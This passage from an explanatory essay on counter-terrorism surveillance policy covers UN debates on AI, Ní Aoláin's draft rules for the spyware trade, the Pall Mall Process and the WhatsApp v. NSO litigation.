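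In its submission to Saul, Privacy International argued for a stricter rule: governments should not even design AI for counter-terrorism until they have demonstrated that they can comply with human rights law. Governments would have to prove this before buying anything, when changing plans costs least. But the rule would also stop a government with a poor record from developing a system that might help it comply, such as software that audits police decisions for bias.

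Saul followed the AI paper with *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), dated 19 June, which addresses law enforcement, counter-terrorism and national security together. The AI Act treats them separately, although the same camera can be used for all three. Eleven civil liberties groups had already contributed to INCLO's *Toxic Surveillance* (2025), a submission on face recognition for his earlier paper.

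### AI in the UN's own strategy

The UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy is a non-binding plan that the General Assembly reviews periodically. According to Just Security, the eighth review called for more use of AI and other digital technologies so that states could catch up with terrorists. Before the ninth review, due in June 2026, the Secretary-General warned that terrorists were exploiting AI and that states might use it without adequate safeguards.

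The article proposed that the ninth review call on states not to use AI that violates human rights law or poses undue risks to rights. It also proposed that UN bodies carry out human rights due diligence when they help states adopt AI. Its examples include reports that the United States used AI to map bombing sites in Caracas in January 2026 and that Israel's military used it to select tens of thousands of targets in Gaza. An error in such a system could kill someone before any court could examine it.

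The UN may soon face the same questions about goTravel, its passenger data software. The current version does not include AI, but the UN has indicated that the next one might. The EU court's limits on self-learning systems would not bind most of the countries that receive the software.

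## The proposed rules for the spyware trade

Spyware is software that an operator secretly installs on a phone or computer to read its contents and metadata, such as locations, contacts and times. It is the only technology for which Ní Aoláin drafted rules herself. Her annex sets out what a spyware company may build, which governments it may sell to and who may sue it. She gives the full reasoning in her April 2023 position paper, *Global Regulation of the Counter-Terrorism Spyware Technology Trade*.

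### What the Pegasus revelations showed

The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, spyware that can infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything. The operator can then read messages, record sound and video, and track the phone's location. Spyware of this kind can also add, change or delete files, so a dishonest operator could plant evidence.

In July 2021 a group of news organisations led by the non-profit Forbidden Stories reported on a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers that Pegasus users might have wanted to target. The investigation linked Pegasus to the hacking of at least hundreds of phones. Ní Aoláin names relatives of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, Spain's prime minister and President Macron of France among those affected. A year later NSO told a European Parliament committee that its customers targeted 12,000 to 13,000 people a year.

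These revelations prove serious abuse in democracies as well as dictatorships, but they don't show what share of the targets were real suspects. Ní Aoláin also accepts that spyware can help agencies stop attacks.

### Why she finds existing controls inadequate

Companies can sign up to voluntary standards, such as the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights or similar guidelines from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In 2013 campaigners used the OECD's complaints system against two firms, Trovicor and Gamma, that they accused of supplying surveillance tools to Bahrain. Neither firm would confirm whether it had supplied them. The German complaints office couldn't compel Trovicor to answer, and closed the case. The British office criticised Gamma and asked in 2015 what it had changed, but Gamma didn't reply.

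Victims can sue, but most never learn they were hacked, and those who do rarely have proof. Companies may also claim the legal immunity that protects their government customers. The Saudi dissident Ghanem al-Masarir overcame Saudi Arabia's immunity in the English High Court in 2022, but his case included an assault in London, and immunity often doesn't cover physical injury. A claim based only on a foreign government reading someone's messages would probably have failed.

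Governments can also refuse export licences. The main international scheme is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree on a list of weapons and sensitive technologies to control. It isn't legally binding, and Israel is not a member. EU law requires national authorities to consider the risk of repression before they license surveillance exports, but doesn't define how much risk is too much.

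Ní Aoláin illustrates the problem with a case about conventional arms. In 2019 the English Court of Appeal ruled that the British government had acted unlawfully by licensing arms for Saudi Arabia without considering the Saudi-led coalition's past violations in Yemen. The government then considered them, called them "isolated incidents" and decided there was no clear risk of more.

### What the annex requires

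States that adopt the annex would have two years from signature to write seven commitments into their own law.

1. **Design.** Companies may not make or sell spyware that automatically collects everything. The user must select each type of data and any contacts to be monitored. The software must also keep a permanent, uneditable record of what the user did, when, and what data they changed. The record must name the producer and the customer.
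2. **Due diligence.** The seller must investigate the buyer and any other likely user, in proportion to the risk of abuse.
3. **Proof of safety.** The company may sell only if it can prove that there is "no tangible risk" of the buyer or likely user breaching human rights law with the product.
4. **Assurances.** A buyer's promise to behave counts as evidence, but isn't enough by itself.
5. **Closed market.** Companies may not sell to agencies of states that haven't signed.
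6. **Lawsuits.** People who can show that they are likely to have been victims may sue the company in ordinary courts.
7. **Compensation.** If the court finds a breach, they receive whatever remedies domestic law allows.

The position paper adds a fourth design rule requiring spyware to have safeguards against misuse, such as systems that flag suspicious activity and "kill switches" that can shut the product off.

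Under the design rules, an agency could still select every type of data on a phone, but the record would show that it had done so, and a judge could ask why. A record of changes would also help a defendant who claimed that the police had planted a file.

Under the third commitment, Ní Aoláin would make the company prove that the sale was safe, because it knows what it checked and whom it sold to. In most civil cases the victim must prove that the defendant was at fault, which is nearly impossible when the evidence is in the files of a spyware company and a secret service.

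The fifth commitment is meant to attract states that want to buy spyware. In Just Security's *Spyware Out of the Shadows*, her team explain that they don't expect repressive governments to welcome the rules. They hope to sign up the democracies where many spyware firms choose to be based, and to have those states require the same of their trading partners. If most home countries and customers joined, companies would have to choose between this market and a smaller one outside it. Governments that wanted the best products would then have to introduce safeguards that a seller could show to a court.

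### A journalist's case

In a hypothetical case, a journalist is investigating the finances of a minister whose government has bought spyware from a company in another country. Both countries have adopted the rules. A forensic laboratory finds traces of an infection on the journalist's phone, and she sues the company in its home courts.

The journalist first has to show that she is likely to have been the victim of a human rights violation connected with the company's product. Ní Aoláin wants spyware to carry an identifier, or watermark, that would let a court establish who made it and who bought it. The court could then order disclosure of the record. Suppose the record shows that on three nights before publication an operator selected her messages, her microphone and one contact, a source inside the ministry. That would be strong evidence that the government was trying to trace a leak rather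 than find a terrorist.

The company must now prove that it investigated the buyer and that there was no tangible risk of abuse. A signed promise from the ministry won't be enough. If newspapers had already reported that the same agency had hacked other journalists, the company would probably lose. If the country had independent courts and no known history of abuse, the company might win, even though the government had wronged her. The draft gives her no claim against the agency.

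Her case could also fail earlier. Nobody is required to tell her she was a target, so she may never look for an infection. The agency might produce a warrant and say her source was a security suspect. The company might have no money to pay her; the German spyware firm FinFisher, for example, became insolvent in December 2021.

The most serious difficulty is that the draft doesn't specify who keeps the record. If the agency keeps it, the agency can refuse to hand it over, and a foreign court will usually be unable to force it to. If the company keeps it, the agency must trust a foreign business with a log of its secret operations, which few agencies would do. A court could instead treat a missing record as evidence against the company. Sellers would then have a reason to insist on contracts that allow the record to be released to a judge.

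### Where the rules are weak

The commitments bind companies but not the agencies that use spyware, and they don't cover tools that a government builds for itself. A state could sign just to keep its supplier, since companies can sell to signatories immediately, while the state has two years to pass the new laws required of it.

Companies can also move. According to the position paper, Cytrox had divisions in Hungary, Israel and North Macedonia. The paper proposes that firms be held responsible for sales by associated companies, but the draft text mentions only companies "domiciled" in a member state. A parent company might therefore avoid the rules by selling through a subsidiary elsewhere. Companies can also change owners. Calcalist's *Endgame for Pegasus?* reports that American investors have taken over NSO.

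The closed market would work only if it were large. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that British intelligence believes about 100 countries have bought commercial hacking tools. Only 27 countries have signed the much milder voluntary code that Britain and France sponsor. Even if all 27 were buyers and joined Ní Aoláin's scheme, nearly three-quarters of the customers would remain outside it. Some members would be rich, so the group's share of spending might be larger than its share of customers, but a company could still stay in business without them.

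The draft also uses the phrase "no tangible risk". Elsewhere the position paper says "no real risk", a standard a court might consider easier to meet. A strict reading of the draft could rule out nearly every sale. NSO's compliance chief told the European Parliament that the company checked every customer in advance, but that working from public information "is never going to be enough". A seller couldn't treat EU membership as proof of safety either, because politicians in Spain, Poland and Greece have been among the reported targets of spyware.

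Ní Aoláin could reply that a company shouldn't make a sale it can't show is safe. This is a reasonable principle for such an invasive product. But governments that want spyware would see that the agreement was close to a ban, and might not sign it.

### Ban it or regulate it?

In 2025, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, argued for an outright ban. One argument for a ban is that spyware is hard to use proportionately, because a phone holds private information about its owner and everyone who writes to them. Another is that spyware generally relies on flaws in ordinary software, and a company that keeps a flaw secret to hack one suspect leaves everyone else with the same phone exposed. A ban would also be simpler to enforce than a test of risk, since a court would only need to establish that somebody had sold the product.

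Ní Aoláin doesn't reject a total ban. She thinks spyware without her design features can never comply with human rights law, so her scheme would ban some products from the start. For the rest, she says regulation could come before a total ban or make one unnecessary. David Kaye, a former UN expert on freedom of expression, has also said a total ban may be needed, but he compares it with the treaty against landmines and expects support to take time. Ní Aoláin argues for regulation on practical grounds, since the trade continues while people debate a ban. Under a ban, as under her scheme, sellers could move to countries that refused to join, and governments could build their own tools.

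In the meantime, she supports a moratorium on transfers of surveillance technology, which the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and several other UN experts had already called for. In April 2022, Costa Rica became the first state to back the idea. A pause would also make companies want governments to finish writing the rules.

### Watching the agencies

Ní Aoláin's demands for intelligence oversight address part of what the annex leaves out. She wants independent overseers to have direct access to agencies' operational systems for random checks and unannounced inspections. They should be able to examine stored data, read the logs of who searched for what, and check that agencies delete what they must. She also wants them to understand the technology well enough to supervise its use.

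Sharing intelligence is a particular problem because an agency loses control over data once it gives it to a foreign partner. Ní Aoláin proposes automatic alerts to overseers when agencies share data, and a halt to sharing with services that consistently violate human rights. She cites the oversight bodies of Denmark and Sweden as examples of good practice.

An overseer with these powers could help the imaginary journalist by reading the record that a foreign court couldn't obtain. But a government that hacks reporters is unlikely to create such an overseer voluntarily.

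### What governments have done since

In March 2023, when Ní Aoláin presented her report, President Biden ordered US agencies not to use commercial spyware that posed significant security risks or significant risks of misuse by foreign governments. The order relies on the US government's buying power. Like her due diligence rule, it takes a product's record of abuse into account, but it gives victims no right to sue and doesn't regulate design. It is unclear how far the order still restricts federal agencies in late 2026. That same month in 2023, eleven states, including the United States, Britain, France and Costa Rica, jointly recognised the need for strict controls on spyware but did not commit to a moratorium.

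Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with commercial hacking tools. It produced *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), which 21 countries signed that April, according to Just Security's *One Step Forward?*. The voluntary code asks governments to "take into account" the risk of repression when they license exports, the kind of duty that Ní Aoláin considers too weak. Governments promise only to explore opportunities to encourage due diligence. The code mentions remedies for victims, but has no reversed burden of proof, no compulsory design features and no closed market.

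Unlike her annex, the code addresses how governments use spyware. It calls for recorded authorisation, independent review and overseers who understand the technology. She recommends similar oversight measures, but the code cites many UN texts without naming her report, and there is no evidence that she influenced it.

Ní Aoláin has become a critic of the code. In June 2026 she published a policy paper that the University of Minnesota Law School (2026), where she teaches, describes as the first systematic analysis of the code's shortcomings. She told Panagiotopoulos that the process had moved from "a denialism of use to an embrace of use". Campaigners could make the same complaint about her own draft, which would also give approved sellers a lawful market. Her best defence is that her rules would be binding and prohibit the worst products.

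The code seems to have changed little so far. Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) reports a study that found little evidence that any signatory had changed its behaviour. Seven signatories, including the United States, France and Germany, still had spyware companies or their infrastructure on their territory. Israel has not joined. NSO used a "transparency report" in January 2026 to advertise its participation in the process, and campaigners accused it of trying to clean up its reputation, according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*.

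On 11 November 2026 fourteen governments also adopted guidelines for the industry. Under these, according to Martin (2026) in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, companies should vet customers, build in technical safeguards, monitor for abuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. These measures are close to Ní Aoláin's due diligence rule and kill switches. But the guidelines let a company sell until a risk appears, whereas she would forbid the sale until the company had proved there was none. Companies need only "consider" remedies for victims, and face no penalty for ignoring the guidelines. Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, reports that the United States backed the guidelines, while human rights groups said they fell short.

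The European Parliament opened an inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware in 2022, the year before Ní Aoláin's report. The EU's export rules date from 2021, and the European Commission planned to start evaluating them in September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants the EU to use the evaluation to require exporters to assess thoroughly whether their products could contribute to abuses. This requirement would bring the rules closer to Ní Aoláin's second commitment, but not to her third.

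### WhatsApp against NSO

The strongest action against a spyware company began in 2019, well before the annex, when WhatsApp sued NSO in California for using its systems to target about 1,400 people with Pegasus. In 2021 an appeals court rejected NSO's claim that it shared its government customers' immunity. WhatsApp won on liability in late 2024, and a jury awarded it damages the next year.

In October 2025, Judge Phyllis Hamilton permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp but cut the punitive damages from $167 million to $4 million, according to Kovacs's *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (2025). The reduced award went to WhatsApp and amounts to less than $3,000 for each person targeted. The ban may hurt NSO more, since the company had told the court that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource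 Centre. MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction* (2025) reports that Hamilton refused to suspend the ban during NSO's appeal. The parties were still filing arguments in May 2026, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

In this case a company had to answer for its spyware in an ordinary court, which is one of Ní Aoláin's elements. But WhatsApp relied on computer misuse laws and its own terms of service, and its engineers could trace an attack through its servers. A journalist has neither advantage. According to EPIC, a privacy group, a court dismissed a case that Salvadoran journalists brought against NSO in the United States, and their appeal depended on whether an American court was a suitable place to hear the case.

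Even WhatsApp has struggled to prove what NSO did next. In 2026 it asked Hamilton to hold the company in contempt for breaking the ban. Its investigator had found 23 new accounts with technical features that he associated with NSO's testing, but WhatsApp wouldn't reveal exactly how he had identified them, for fear of helping spyware makers hide. In October Hamilton ruled that the evidence wasn't clear and convincing (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Under Ní Aoláin's rules, the judge could have asked to see NSO's own uneditable record, and WhatsApp might have been able to prove its case without revealing its methods.
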